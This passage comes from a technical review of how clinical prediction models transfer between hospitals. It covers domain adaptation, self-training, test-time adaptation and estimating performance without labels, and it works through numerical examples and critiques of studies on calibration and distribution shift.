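Some clinical papers use "domain adaptation" for methods that need outcomes from the new hospital. In *Using Domain Adaptation and Inductive Transfer Learning to Improve Patient Outcome Prediction*, Mutnuri, Stelfox and colleagues trained networks on intensive-care patients in Alberta, then retrained them on patients in Boston whose outcomes were known. The retrained networks beat models without transfer in 45 of 56 comparisons, but in only 3 of 8 when the researchers used 1% of the training data (about 250 patients for predicting death).

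*Domain Adaptation Strategies for Transformer-Based Disease Prediction Using Electronic Health Records* compares supervised and unsupervised methods for adapting the Ex-Med-BERT model from IBM Explorys, a large US database, to the UK Biobank. Across six clinical outcomes, adaptation outperformed fine-tuning (further training on labelled target patients), especially when target data were limited. This suggests the source data remain useful during adaptation. The result is weaker evidence for adapting models without labels, because the supervised methods contributed to it.

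### A Medicaid model moved from Washington to Virginia

The most direct evidence on calibration comes from Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. In *Transferring healthcare risk prediction models between Medicaid populations*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) predicted whether members of a programme for high-risk patients would visit an emergency department or be admitted to hospital within a year. 9.4% of members did so in Washington state, and 25.6% did in Virginia.

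| Model | AUROC in Virginia | ECE in Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression from Washington | 0.725 | 0.744 |
| The same method with reweighted Washington data | 0.634 | 0.026 |
| Adversarial network | 0.651 | 0.039 |
| Logistic regression on 2,023 Virginia members | 0.628 | 0.215 |
| Combination of seven models | 0.728 | 0.011 |

Basu and colleagues attribute the ECE of 0.744 to the higher outcome rate in Virginia, which would make the Washington model underestimate risk. But underestimation can't produce an error that large. A model that gave everyone a risk of zero would have an ECE of only 0.256. The reported figure equals 1 − 0.256, which is what a model would score if it gave almost everyone a risk near 100%. Correcting for the higher outcome rate would have made the error worse.

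Differences in the records may explain such extreme predictions. In the year before the prediction, Washington members averaged 0.00 recorded hospital stays and Virginia members averaged 3.72. Scaling a model to Washington's tiny variation would turn ordinary Virginia values into enormous inputs. Medications showed the opposite pattern, with an average of 6.9 in Washington and none in Virginia.

The adversarial network's far lower ECE of 0.039 doesn't show that alignment repairs calibration without labels. If the network had been calibrated in Washington and its features had matched perfectly, its average predicted risk in Virginia would have been 9.4%, and its ECE at least 0.162. So either the alignment was incomplete or Virginia outcomes influenced the model. The outcomes could have influenced it in at least one way, because Basu and colleagues used the networks' loss on Virginia data to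 decide when to stop training. The combined model used Virginia labels more heavily, learning how to weight the other models from the labels of 18,208 members.

Alignment also did worse than plain transfer at ranking patients, with an AUROC of 0.651 against 0.725. The adversarial network detected none of the Native American members who had the outcome, but the test set contained only 53 Native American members. The discrimination results need some caution because they seem to come from a different sample than the calibration results. The published sensitivities, specificities and precisions are consistent with each other only if about 66% of the tested members had the outcome.

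Basu and colleagues conclude that the simplest approach, recalibrating the Washington model by isotonic regression on Virginia outcomes, can match the complex methods. A hospital without outcome labels can't do this recalibration.

### Standardisation against heavier correction

Yasar, Yagin and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, trained models to sort pancreatic tumours into two subtypes, classical and basal-like, from their gene activity. They used 140 tumours from one US research collection as the source and 150 from another as the target. They recalibrated the predictions on 28 source tumours and used the target labels only to score the results.

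The simplest preparation, z-scoring, standardises each gene within each collection. With it, a combination of the three best models reached an AUROC of 0.961. The same combination reached 0.918 with CORAL and 0.870 with ComBat, a method from genetics that estimates and removes each collection's effect on every gene. The researchers attribute the lower scores to the heavier corrections, which they say removed differences between the subtypes as well as between the collections.

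The two collections differed little on the genes that define the subtypes, so there was little to correct. A classifier could hardly tell the collections apart from those genes, with an AUROC of 0.58. The collection a tumour came from explained 1.0% of the variation in those genes, while its subtype explained 32.6%. CORAL also has to estimate covariance matrices. Even with 50 genes, each matrix has 1,275 distinct entries, and 150 tumours give only rough estimates of them.

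However, the researchers defined the subtypes in a way that favoured z-scoring. They z-scored two sets of genes within each collection and labelled each tumour by which set had the higher average, so standardising the model's inputs in the same way repeats part of the labelling rule. The subtypes were also about equally common in both collections (57% and 49% classical), so the methods did not have to handle a large difference in outcome rates. The paper calls z-scoring each collection separately naive transfer, but it is a light form of alignment because it matches means and spreads.

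With z-scoring, the study's combined model ranked patients best, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.067, compared with 0.031 for the best-calibrated single model, which had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.938.

### Tuning without target labels

Whether each of these methods helps can depend on its settings, such as λ, the kernel width, the size of the hospital classifier and the length of training. Zhao and colleagues trained DANN to recognise digits, adapting it between three collections of handwritten and photographed images in which the digits had different frequencies. Accuracy on the target rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training images kept rising. A developer who saw only the source accuracy would have trained for too long.

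Held-out source patients are a sound basis for choosing a model, but a poor one for choosing the alignment weight λ. Alignment often lowers accuracy at the source and helps only at the target, so tuning λ on source patients tends to lead to little or no alignment. Zhang, Chen and Bui set λ to 0.2 in all their adversarial experiments, but the best number of layers in the hospital classifier still differed between the two directions of transfer.

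Developers with data from several source hospitals can treat one of them as the target, hide its labels during training, and then use those labels to see which settings worked. Repeating this for each hospital shows how often aligning features across hospitals beats training without alignment, and how badly alignment can fail. The developers then finalize the settings before applying them to the real target.

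Practising on other hospitals only works if the real target differs from the source in a similar way to them. *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* is a benchmark of models that detect heart murmurs from sound recordings. The same adversarial method raised the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.916 on a uniform collection and lowered it from 0.727 to 0.675 on one that mixed recordings from several sources. A developer who had practised only on the first collection would have expected a large gain on the second.

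## Pretrained models, self-training and updates at the time of use

Reweighting and feature alignment usually need records or summaries from the source hospital, which may be able to share only the finished model. A target hospital can use that model and its own unlabelled records to continue the model's general training, retrain the model on the model's own predictions, or adjust it as new patients arrive. These methods can improve the model's ranking of patients. But they get information about outcomes only from the source model, so they can also preserve its errors or make it more confident in them.

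### Pretraining on records without outcomes

A pretrained model, also called a foundation model, learns general patterns from a large collection of data before anyone trains it for a particular prediction. With health records, it usually learns by predicting the next code in a patient's history, such as a diagnosis, drug or laboratory test. This teaches it to summarise each history as a list of numbers. A small additional model called a head, often a logistic regression, then turns the summary into a risk estimate. Pretraining needs no outcome labels, but training the head does.

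Guo, Fries and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model*, tested CLMBR-T-base, a model pretrained on the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients. They applied it at SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, and to the MIMIC-IV records from Boston. In some tests they first resumed the next-code exercise on local records, a step called continued pretraining. They then predicted eight outcomes, including death in hospital, readmission and severe anaemia, and averaged the results:

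| Model | AUROC, Toronto | ECE, Toronto | AUROC, Boston | ECE, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting trained on local labels | 0.855 | 0.015 | 0.807 | 0.016 |
| Shared model with a local head | 0.880 | 0.005 | 0.828 | 0.007 |
| The same after continued pretraining | 0.901 | 0.006 | 0.848 | 0.005 |

Continued pretraining raised the AUROC by about 0.02 at both hospitals and hardly changed the ECE. The ECE was already low because Guo and colleagues had trained every head on local outcomes. The study therefore doesn't show how well calibrated a head trained at Stanford would have been in Toronto.

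After continued pretraining, a head trained on only 128 local patients, usually half of them with the outcome, matched the average AUROC of gradient boosting trained on all the local labels. But the experiment used many more than 128 labels. Guo and colleagues tuned each head on a full labelled validation set, which in Toronto contained up to about 5,700 patients. Where 0.6% of patients die, finding the 64 deaths for a balanced sample also means knowing the outcomes of about 11,000 patients. Because the training samples were balanced, the researchers applied the prior-odds correction, using the local outcome rate, before measuring the ECE.

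A hospital without labels would have to use a head trained elsewhere. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* tested this with Lang1, a language model built for hospital use. When the researchers trained it on readmissions in New York and tested it in Boston, its AUROC was 1.2% lower than after training on Boston labels. Llama, a general-purpose model, had a 2.5% higher AUROC with the New York labels than with the Boston ones, probably because there were more of them. Labels from another hospital can therefore be nearly as good as local ones for ranking patients, but AUROC doesn't measure whether the predicted risks were accurate.

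A model may not even rank patients well by risk at a new hospital. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* applied an unchanged intensive-care mortality model to three databases. The AUROC was 0.834 in the American eICU and 0.868 in the Swiss HiRID, but 0.489 in the Amsterdam database, which is no better than chance.

### Carrying predictions across coding systems

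Coding differences can prevent a shared model from using much of a patient's record. CLMBR-T-base has a fixed vocabulary of 65,536 codes and drops any others, so it generally processed 51% fewer coded events in Toronto, and 31% fewer in Boston, than models that Guo and colleagues pretrained locally from scratch. *LLM Embeddings Match EHR Foundation Models*, a summary of a study by Hegselmann and colleagues, reports that only a minority of UK Biobank codes could be mapped to this vocabulary. The study also tested a general language model, which could read the rest and performed worse when the researchers restricted it to the codes that CLMBR-T-base recognised.

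Kirchler, Ferro, Lorenzini and colleagues (2026) used a similar idea in *Large language models improve transferability of electronic health record-based predictions*. Their method, GRASP, uses a language model to convert the description of each medical code into a list of numbers called an embedding. Codes with similar meanings get similar embeddings, even if they come from different coding systems. A second network uses the embeddings of the codes in a patient's history to predict the risk of 21 diseases and of death.

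Kirchler and colleagues trained this second network on 391,921 people in the UK Biobank and applied it, without further training, to 253,991 people in Finland and 386,755 patients of the Mount Sinai health system in New York. Compared with the same kind of network using random embeddings, GRASP ranked people significantly better for 12 of the 22 outcomes in Finland and 5 in New York.

They also tested GRASP on New York records that had not been converted to the UK data's common coding standard. They measured ranking by the C-index, a version of the AUROC for the time until an event. GRASP improved the C-index over a model using only age and sex by 0.056 with converted diagnosis codes and by 0.036 with the original American codes. Despite the better ranking, the risks still needed recalibrating for new populations.

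The two studies used local outcomes at different steps:

| Step | Guo and colleagues | Kirchler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General pretraining | Stanford records, no local labels | Descriptions of codes, no patient records |
| Adapting to local records | Continued pretraining, no labels | None |
| Training the predictor | Local labels | UK Biobank outcomes |
| Getting the risks right | Local labels, or the local outcome rate in the small-sample tests | Recalibration, which needs local outcomes |

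### Blood cells from four sources

Pretrained image models can fail more severely. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, evaluated 15 pretrained image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of features. They froze each encoder and trained a logistic regression on its features to sort white blood cells into five types. They used labelled images from one public collection for training and tested the classifiers on three others made with different equipment.

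Macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the cell types) was between 0.98 and 0.997 on held-out images from the original collection, and between 0.25 and 0.70 on the other three collections. DinoBloom-L, an encoder specialised for blood cells, ranked first on the original collection but tenth on images from a Munich laboratory, even though its pretraining data included those images. Pretraining on a laboratory's images therefore does not guarantee good results there.

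Calibration worsened just as sharply. In this study, the ECE compares the model's confidence in its chosen cell type with how often that choice is right. It rose from 0.004 on the original collection to an average of 0.35 on the others, where the models gave wrong predictions with high confidence. Temperature scaling fitted on the original collection reduced the ECE only to 0.32, because predictions on that collection were already calibrated. Fitting it with target labels reduced the ECE to 0.07, and 32 labelled target images were enough to reach 0.09.

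The encoders' features still contained a great deal of information about the equipment. A simple classifier using those features identified the collection an image came from with 99.7% accuracy, even when every collection had the same mix of cell types.

### Self-training on the model's own predictions

Self-training lets a hospital retrain the whole model without labels from anywhere:

1. Run the source model on the target hospital's unlabelled patients.
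2. Keep the confident predictions, for example those above 90% or below 10%, and treat them as labels. These are called pseudo-labels.
3. Retrain the model on the pseudo-labelled patients.
4. Predict again with the new model and repeat.

This can help when the confident predictions are right and the uncertain patients resemble the confident ones. It can't correct confident mistakes. Suppose that 120 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. Eighty of them have a typical X-ray pattern that the model recognises, and 40 have an atypical pattern that also occurs in 60 patients without pneumonia:

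| X-ray | Patients | With pneumonia | True risk | Original prediction | After self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 80 | 80 | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Atypical | 100 | 40 | 40% | 5% | 0% |
| Clear | 820 | 0 | 0% | 1% | 0% |

The original model misses the 40 atypical cases, a third of the total. Every prediction is confident enough to keep, so those 40 patients enter the training data labelled as healthy. The retrained model lowers their predicted risk from 5% to 0%, and further rounds change nothing. Its sensitivity is still 67%, but the hospital would measure 100% if it checked the model against the pseudo-labels. If the hospital used the original probabilities as labels, instead of rounding them to yes or no, the retrained model would only reproduce the original predictions of 95%, 5% and 1%.

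Self-training worked under better conditions in a study of cultured cancer cells. Liimatainen, Kananen and colleagues (2019), in *Iterative unsupervised domain adaptation for generalized cell detection from brightfield z-stacks*, trained a network to find cells of one type in microscope images and applied it to three others. It produced few false positives on those types but missed many cells. To include weak detections, the researchers labelled every peak in the network's output above a low threshold of 0.2 as a cell, and they retrained the network over six rounds. The F1 score for the hardest cell type rose from 0.65 to 0.84.

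Half of the training images in each round were still annotated source images. Liimatainen and colleagues kept them because false predictions could otherwise grow from round to round. A hospital that receives only the model, without the source images, doesn't have this protection.

Self-training is also harder for rare diseases, because few or no patients may have a predicted risk high enough for a positive pseudo-label. *Source‐free domain adaptation for multi‐institutional chest X‐ray images*, which concerns tuberculosis, instead ranks the patients and controls what share get positive labels. In the pneumonia example, labelling the top 12% as positive would include all 80 typical patients and 40 of the 100 atypical ones. The retrained model would then give atypical patients the correct risk of 40%, but if the hospital wrongly set the share at 8%, it would again give them 0%. The method therefore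 depends on knowing the local disease rate, which self-training can't supply.

### Replacing the normalisation statistics

Test-time adaptation changes a model while it is in use, based on the patients it is currently processing. The simplest version changes only the numbers a network uses to standardise its internal features. In a layer with batch normalisation, each feature value x becomes

γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

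Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the source data, and γ and β are constants learned in training. The hospital replaces μ and σ with the values from its own recent patients. If a new scanner raises every value by the same amount, subtracting the new mean removes the change.

But the mean also depends on how many of the patients are ill. Suppose a feature averages 0 in healthy patients and 4 in ill ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. In the source data half the patients are ill, so the overall mean is 2, and the model flags anyone above the mean. A new scanner adds 3 to every value:

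| Target patients | Healthy patients flagged before the update | Healthy patients flagged after it |
|---|---|---|
| New scanner, half are ill | 84% | 2% |
| New scanner, 5% are ill | 84% | 42% |
| Same scanner, 5% are ill | 2% | 42% |

The update works perfectly when the disease is as common as it was in the source data. When only 5% of patients are ill, the new mean is just above the average for healthy patients, so the model flags almost half of them. This happens even if the scanner hasn't changed and the model worked before the update.

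Sharma and Tapadiva found the same pattern when they standardised the blood-cell features with target statistics. Standardising helped when the five cell types were equally common, but it lowered macro-F1 by 0.07 when the mix resembled normal blood, with 62% neutrophils and 1% basophils. Estimating the cell mix by the confusion-matrix method and correcting for it lowered macro-F1 in all 18 combinations of collection and cell mix, because the equipment had changed how each cell type looked.

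Sharma and Tapadiva obtained better results by balancing the statistics. They predicted each cell's type, averaged the features within each predicted type, and gave those averages equal weight. Macro-F1 rose in all 18 combinations, by 0.059 on average. The ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.29, or to 0.25 with temperature scaling from the source, so the confidence scores were still poorly calibrated.

Small batches make any such statistics unstable. With 16 cells in the normal-blood mix, balanced statistics improved the results on average but made them worse in 46.5% of the random draws. With 128 cells, they still made the results worse in a third of the draws. If each batch contains only one patient, a feature with a single value per patient equals its own mean, so standardising turns it into zero for everyone.

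### Minimising entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. For a yes-or-no outcome with predicted risk p,

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The entropy of a predicted risk is highest at 50%, where it is 0.69, and falls to 0.50 at 20% or 80% and 0.06 at 1% or 99%. Tent, the best-known method based on reducing entropy, adjusts the scale (γ) and shift (β) in the model's normalisation layers to lower the average entropy of its predictions on the target data. The reasoning is that confident predictions tend to be more accurate, so making a model more confident on new data may also make it more accurate.

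The effect on risks follows from the slope of the entropy curve. With z = logit(p),

dH/dz = −p(1 − p) · z

An update lowers the entropy by raising z when the predicted risk is above 50% and lowering z when it is below 50%. Predicted risks therefore move towards 0 or 1, whatever the patients' true risks are. Suppose repeated updates double every patient's log-odds. A predicted risk of 80% becomes 94%, and one of 20% becomes 5.9%. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but a previously calibrated model now has a calibration slope of 0.5. Among 1,000 patients with a true risk of 20%, it predicts 59 events instead of 200. Sharpening improves calibration only if the original predictions were too close to 50%.

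Experiments on everyday photographs gave similar results. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), Tent tripled the calibration error on noisy images, and the error kept growing as the updates continued. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) tried to repair calibration by returning adapted predictions to their original entropy. Doing this only for predictions that adaptation had made more confident gave an ECE of 5.2%, whereas doing it only for the others left the ECE at 11.8%.

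The updates change constants that affect every patient, so the majority can also shift the predictions for others. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) showed how this happens in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, using tissue images from Camelyon17. They trained a network on images from one hospital and applied it to another, where 50.4% of images showed a tumour. Before adaptation, the network classified only 15.0% of the new images as tumour. The new hospital's staining or equipment had moved many tumour images across the decision boundary, where they were mixed with normal ones. Entropy minimisation made the network more confident that this mixed group was normal, which led it to classify more tumour images as normal, until it classified every image that way.

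At another hospital, the same procedure raised the predicted tumour share from 37.2% to 47.6%, close to the true 50.2%. So whether it helped depended on how distorted the predictions were at the start. Nielen and colleagues report that Tent raised accuracy, averaged over tumour and normal images, from 87.4% to 87.9% across all pairs of hospitals. But for a substantial share of the pairs, accuracy fell to about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

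### Why rare diseases make these updates dangerous

If 1% of patients have a disease, 72% of batches of 32 patients contain no cases. For these batches, predicting no disease for everyone is correct and has the lowest entropy. Each such batch pushes the network further towards that prediction, and it may miss the next real case. *Cross-Sample Augmented Test-Time Adaptation for Personalized Intraoperative Hypotension Prediction* (2025) describes this shortage of cases in surgery, where most patients have few episodes of low blood pressure to learn from. Its method adds similar data from other patients.

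Some methods try to prevent collapse by rewarding varied predictions. SHOT, which adapts a model without source data, combines pseudo-labels with a penalty of the form

average entropy of the predictions − entropy of the average prediction

A model that perfectly identifies the 1% of patients with a disease scores 0 − 0.06 = −0.06. A model that confidently classifies half of all patients as ill scores 0 − 0.69 = −0.69, which counts as better because lower scores are better. In the blood-cell study, SHOT lowered average macro-F1 in 10 of the 18 combinations.

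Nielen and colleagues prevent collapse by giving each predicted class the same total weight in the entropy calculation. This raised accuracy on the Camelyon17 images to 96.5%, but tumour and normal images were about equally common there. When 1% of patients have the disease, the earlier model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 107 of every 1,000, nearly all of them healthy. Equal weighting would give these 107 patients half the total weight, so many of the updates would make the model more confident in false alarms.

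### Medical tests of accuracy and calibration

Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology*, carried out 2,958 runs with five networks on two collections of tissue images, including Camelyon17. They compared 16 adaptation methods with no adaptation. These are the average changes for five of the methods:

| Method | What it changes | Change in AUROC | Change in ECE |
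|---|---|---|---|
| New normalisation statistics | μ and σ | −0.016 | +0.010 |
| Tent | γ and β, to lower entropy | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| T3A | Typical features of each class, from confident predictions | −0.134 | +0.199 |
| LAME | Predictions, so that similar images get similar ones | 0.000 | +0.027 |
| SICL | Confidence, according to how stable a prediction is when the image style varies | 0.000 | −0.001 |

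None of the 16 methods improved the average AUROC or ECE by more than 0.001. T3A hurt performance by far the most. Like self-training, it relies on the model's own confident predictions.

In 54 runs, the AUROC changed by less than 0.02 while the ECE rose by more than 0.05. LAME accounted for 31 of these, which is nearly a fifth of all LAME runs.

Tent did no harm on average here, although Nielen and colleagues saw it collapse on images from the same five hospitals. The difference may lie in how much the model could change in each study. Smaller updates are safer, but they achieved almost nothing in this benchmark. Bahumanya and colleagues made one update per batch over 15,000 images from each hospital, and most of the layers were frozen in three of their five networks. They also trained on a separate image collection, whereas Nielen and colleagues trained on a single hospital.

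Studies of segmentation, in which software outlines an organ or tumour, also found no dependable method. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) compared 20 methods on seven kinds of medical image. No approach was best everywhere, and several methods became significantly worse when the centres or devices differed greatly. *Should This Case Be Adapted?* (2026) found that adaptation barely changed average accuracy in heart images but made the outline worse in more than half the cases.

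## Checking the type of shift and the model's performance without labels

The wrong correction can make a model's risk estimates worse. Without outcome labels, a hospital can still test its records for signs of a particular type of shift, or estimate how well the original or corrected model performs on its patients. These checks catch some mistakes, but each depends on an assumption, often the same one the correction depends on.

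### Identifying the shift from images and scores

In their 2024 paper, Roschewitz and colleagues describe a procedure for imaging models that uses labelled source images and unlabelled target images:

1. Compare the model's scores at the two hospitals with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.
2. Turn every image into a list of features with a separate, general-purpose network, and compare the two sets of features by their maximum mean discrepancy. Shuffling the images between the hospitals many times shows how large a discrepancy chance alone would produce.
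3. If neither comparison finds a significant difference, report no shift.
4. Otherwise, estimate the target's outcome rate from its unlabelled images and resample the source images to match that rate.
5. Compare the features again. If the difference has gone, report prevalence shift alone.
6. If it remains, the images themselves have changed. Compare the scores again. If they differed before the resampling but no longer do, report a mixture of prevalence shift and changed images. Otherwise report changed images alone.

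The procedure needs to compare both features and scores because they detect different shifts. With 1,000 chest X-rays, comparing features detected a change of scanner or a change in the share of women every time, but a change in the rate of pneumonia only 65% of the time. Comparing scores was better at detecting changes in disease rates and worse at detecting the other shifts. Together, the two comparisons detected nearly every shift. The best features came from networks trained without labels, including one trained only on everyday photographs.

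Roschewitz and colleagues tested the procedure on Spanish chest X-rays from two scanners, American mammograms from six, and retinal photographs from the United States, India and France. With 500 images, it correctly identified a shift in prevalence 91% of the time and a change in the images 87% of the time. It recognised a simultaneous change in pneumonia rate and share of women 75% of the time.

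The researchers created these shifts by resampling each collection, for example by raising the share of X-rays with pneumonia from 4% to 20%. The identification rates therefore measure how well the procedure separates clean examples of each shift, and shifts between real hospitals may be less clean. Step 5 also treats the lack of a significant difference as evidence of prevalence shift, but the hospital may have too few images to detect a mild scanner effect.

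The single-test example shows how the procedure can fail with very simple data. The estimated outcome rate is 49.7%, and resampling the source to that rate makes exactly 40% of tests positive, as at the target. The procedure therefore classifies the change as prevalence shift, even if the real cause is a different mix of patients or a new assay. Such a coincidence is less likely with images.

The category of changed images is also too broad for choosing a correction. Roschewitz and colleagues call it covariate shift, which they define to include both new scanners and new kinds of patient. A new scanner may call for realigned scores, while a new mix of patients may need no correction. To tell the two apart, Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding records of patient characteristics and the equipment used.

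No version of the procedure can detect a change in outcomes without a change in the images. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of revised treatment protocols, which can change patients' risks without changing the model's inputs. If a hospital's patients have the same X-rays but die half as often, the procedure detects no shift at step 3, and the model's predicted risks are about twice as high as they should be.

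### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Another approach is to ask how often the model is right at the target hospital, whatever the cause of the shift. Let s be the model's confidence in its yes-or-no prediction, which is the predicted risk for a flagged patient and 1 minus the risk for anyone else, if the threshold is 50%. There are three common estimators of accuracy:

- Average confidence: estimated accuracy = average s at the target
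- Difference of confidences (DoC): estimated accuracy = source accuracy − (average s at the source − average s at the target)
- Average thresholded confidence (ATC): find the cut-off c for which the share of source patients with s > c equals the source accuracy. The estimated accuracy is the share of target patients with s > c.

Suppose a model has these results for 100 patients at each hospital:

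| Confidence | Source patients | Correct predictions at the source | Target patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 46 | 30 |
| 85% | 30 | 24 | 30 |
| 65% | 20 | 10 | 40 |

At the source, the model's accuracy is 80% but its average confidence is 86%, so it is overconfident. The first estimate of target accuracy is the average confidence at the target, which is 80%. DoC subtracts the 6-point fall in confidence from the source accuracy and gives 74%. For ATC, any cut-off between 65% and 85% leaves 80% of source patients above it, matching the source accuracy. Only 60% of target patients are above it, so the ATC estimate is 60%.

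If predictions at each level of confidence are right as often as at the source hospital, the true accuracy is about 72%. DoC comes closest in this example, but another method could come closest with different numbers. None of the three methods would detect the drop in accuracy if a new scanner made the model wrong more often at the same confidence.

Accuracy is also a poor measure for rare diseases, because a model that flags no one is 99% accurate when 1% of patients are ill. *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies DoC and ATC separately to flagged and unflagged patients. This gives estimates of the positive predictive value (PPV) and the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients without the disease. Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients and these estimates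 are 60% and 95%. The flagged group then contains 120 true cases and the unflagged group 40 missed ones, so the estimated sensitivity is 120/160, or 75%. Repeating the calculation at 100 thresholds gives an estimate of the AUROC.

### Three collections of chest X-rays

Flühmann and colleagues trained separate models for three chest conditions on each of three large X-ray collections, two American and one Spanish. They then estimated each model's performance on the other two collections and compared the estimates with the labels. The table gives the average error in percentage points:

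| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 6.4 | 12.4 | 10.3 | 47.6 | 7.9 |
| DoC, all patients together | 6.8 | 14.6 | 7.5 | 19.2 | 6.4 |
| DoC, flagged and unflagged separately | 3.6 | 18.8 | 3.5 | 15.5 | 12.2 |
| ATC, all patients together | 6.4 | 16.0 | 7.3 | 23.6 | 5.2 |
| ATC, flagged and unflagged separately | 2.8 | 10.5 | 3.1 | 14.8 | 7.4 |

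ATC with separate cut-offs did best overall. It estimated accuracy and specificity well, but its estimates of sensitivity and PPV were much rougher. An error of 15 points in the PPV could mean that a hospital expecting 40% of alerts to be right finds that only 25% are. Average confidence estimated PPV so badly because the models were poorly calibrated to begin with. Its error was almost as large, at 47.1 points, on new images from the collection used for training.

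To see what happens when a model relies on a misleading clue, the researchers added white bars to some X-rays, mostly those showing fluid around the lungs. The bars matched the diagnosis in 80% of the training images. When more of the test images broke this pattern, the model performed worse, and the estimators detected the decline but underestimated it. They overestimated performance on the minority of patients whose images broke the pattern, because the model was overconfident about those patients.

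Every method failed in some way when prevalence shifted. Flühmann and colleagues varied the share of images with fluid from 5% to 95%; the original share was 38%. Applying ATC or DoC to all patients together gave good estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which hardly changed, but poor estimates of PPV. Applying them separately to flagged and unflagged patients estimated PPV better, though still with large errors, and estimated sensitivity and specificity worse.

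A model that outputs only "flag" or "don't flag" shows why. With a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and a disease rate of 10%, its PPV is 47% and its negative predictive value is 97.6%. If the disease rate doubles to 20%, the true PPV rises to 67%. But the model's confidence for flagged patients is unchanged, so DoC and ATC still estimate 47%. Since the model now flags 24% of patients, the estimates imply a disease rate of 13% and a sensitivity of 86%, when the true figures are 20% and 80%.

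Later work has reduced the errors but has not solved this problem. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, 2026) fit separate calibration settings for each predicted class. They tested this on skin-lesion images from seven other institutions and on artificially corrupted everyday photographs. The average error fell from 6.6 to 5.8 points for estimated accuracy and from 31.2 to 27.0 points for estimated PPV. When a set of test photographs contained only the two rarest classes, the error in estimated accuracy fell from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still too large to guide a decision.

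Ranking several models may be easier than estimating how good any one of them is. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models at new hospitals by how cleanly their scores separated the unlabelled images. In the best result, the rank correlation with the models' true performance was 0.943, which for six models means that one adjacent pair was in the wrong order. Even a perfect ranking would not show whether the top model was good enough to use.

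### Transporting the error and the AUROC

Statisticians usually start by assuming covariate shift, which lets them estimate a model's performance at the target from source outcomes. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Morrison and colleagues compare three ways to estimate it.

Weighting multiplies each source patient's squared error by the patient's importance weight w(x) and takes the average. Outcome modelling instead uses source patients to estimate the true risk r(x) for each kind of patient. If the clinical model predicts p(x), the expected squared error is

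h(x) = r(x) · (1 − p(x))² + (1 − r(x)) · p(x)²

and the estimate is the average of h(x) over the target's patients. The doubly robust estimator combines the two:

average of h(x) over target patients + average of w(x) · (squared error − h(x)) over source patients

In the frailty example, the clinical model gives everyone a risk of 20%, but the true risk is 30% for frail patients and 10% for the others. The expected squared error is 0.22 for frail patients and 0.10 for the others. Half the source patients are frail, so the Brier score there is 0.16. At the target, where 80% are frail, it is 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.196, and weighting the source patients gives the same result.

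Now suppose the outcome model is wrong and gives an expected error of 0.16 for everyone. Outcome modelling alone would return 0.16. The doubly robust estimator adds the weighted average of what the outcome model missed:

0.5 × 1.6 × (0.22 − 0.16) + 0.5 × 0.4 × (0.10 − 0.16) = 0.036

The total is the correct 0.196. If instead the weights are wrong but the outcome model is right, the added term averages zero. The estimator therefore needs only one of the two models to be right.

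Morrison and colleagues confirmed this in simulations, where the unadjusted source error was 12% too low. When both models were wrong, all the estimators were biased. In their lung cancer example, weighting gave a Brier score of 0.052 for the US population, while outcome modelling and the doubly robust estimator both gave 0.049. The standard error was 0.0075 for weighting, 0.0067 for the doubly robust estimator and 0.0049 for outcome modelling, which is more precise because it relies entirely on one model.

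The only features that matter to these estimates are those associated with the size of the model's errors, such as frailty in the example. Steingrimsson and colleagues call these "prediction error modifiers". If none of them differ between the hospitals, the error measured at the source hospital applies at the new one without adjustment.

The AUROC needs pairs of patients, one with the outcome and one without. With outcome modelling, the estimate comes from all pairs of target patients i and j:

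AUROC = Σ r(xᵢ)(1 − r(xⱼ)) · [1 if pᵢ > pⱼ] / Σ r(xᵢ)(1 − r(xⱼ))

Each pair (i, j) counts according to the probability that i has the outcome and j does not, and tied predictions count as half. With weighting, the pairs come from the source, and each counts w(xᵢ) · w(xⱼ) times. *Estimating the area under the ROC curve when transporting a prediction model* (Li, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2022) develops estimators of this kind and applies them to the same lung cancer populations. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) extends the approach to sensitivity and specificity, so a hospital can also use it to choose a threshold. *Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance* (2022) warns that the weighted version can perform poorly when the weights are badly estimated.

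In the single-test example, these formulas give an AUROC of 0.773 at the target hospital. This is correct if only the mix of patients has changed, but if the hospital has a new assay, the true AUROC is 0.699. Double robustness doesn't prevent this error, because it protects against mistakes in estimating the weights or the source risks, not against a difference in risk between source and target patients with the same test result.

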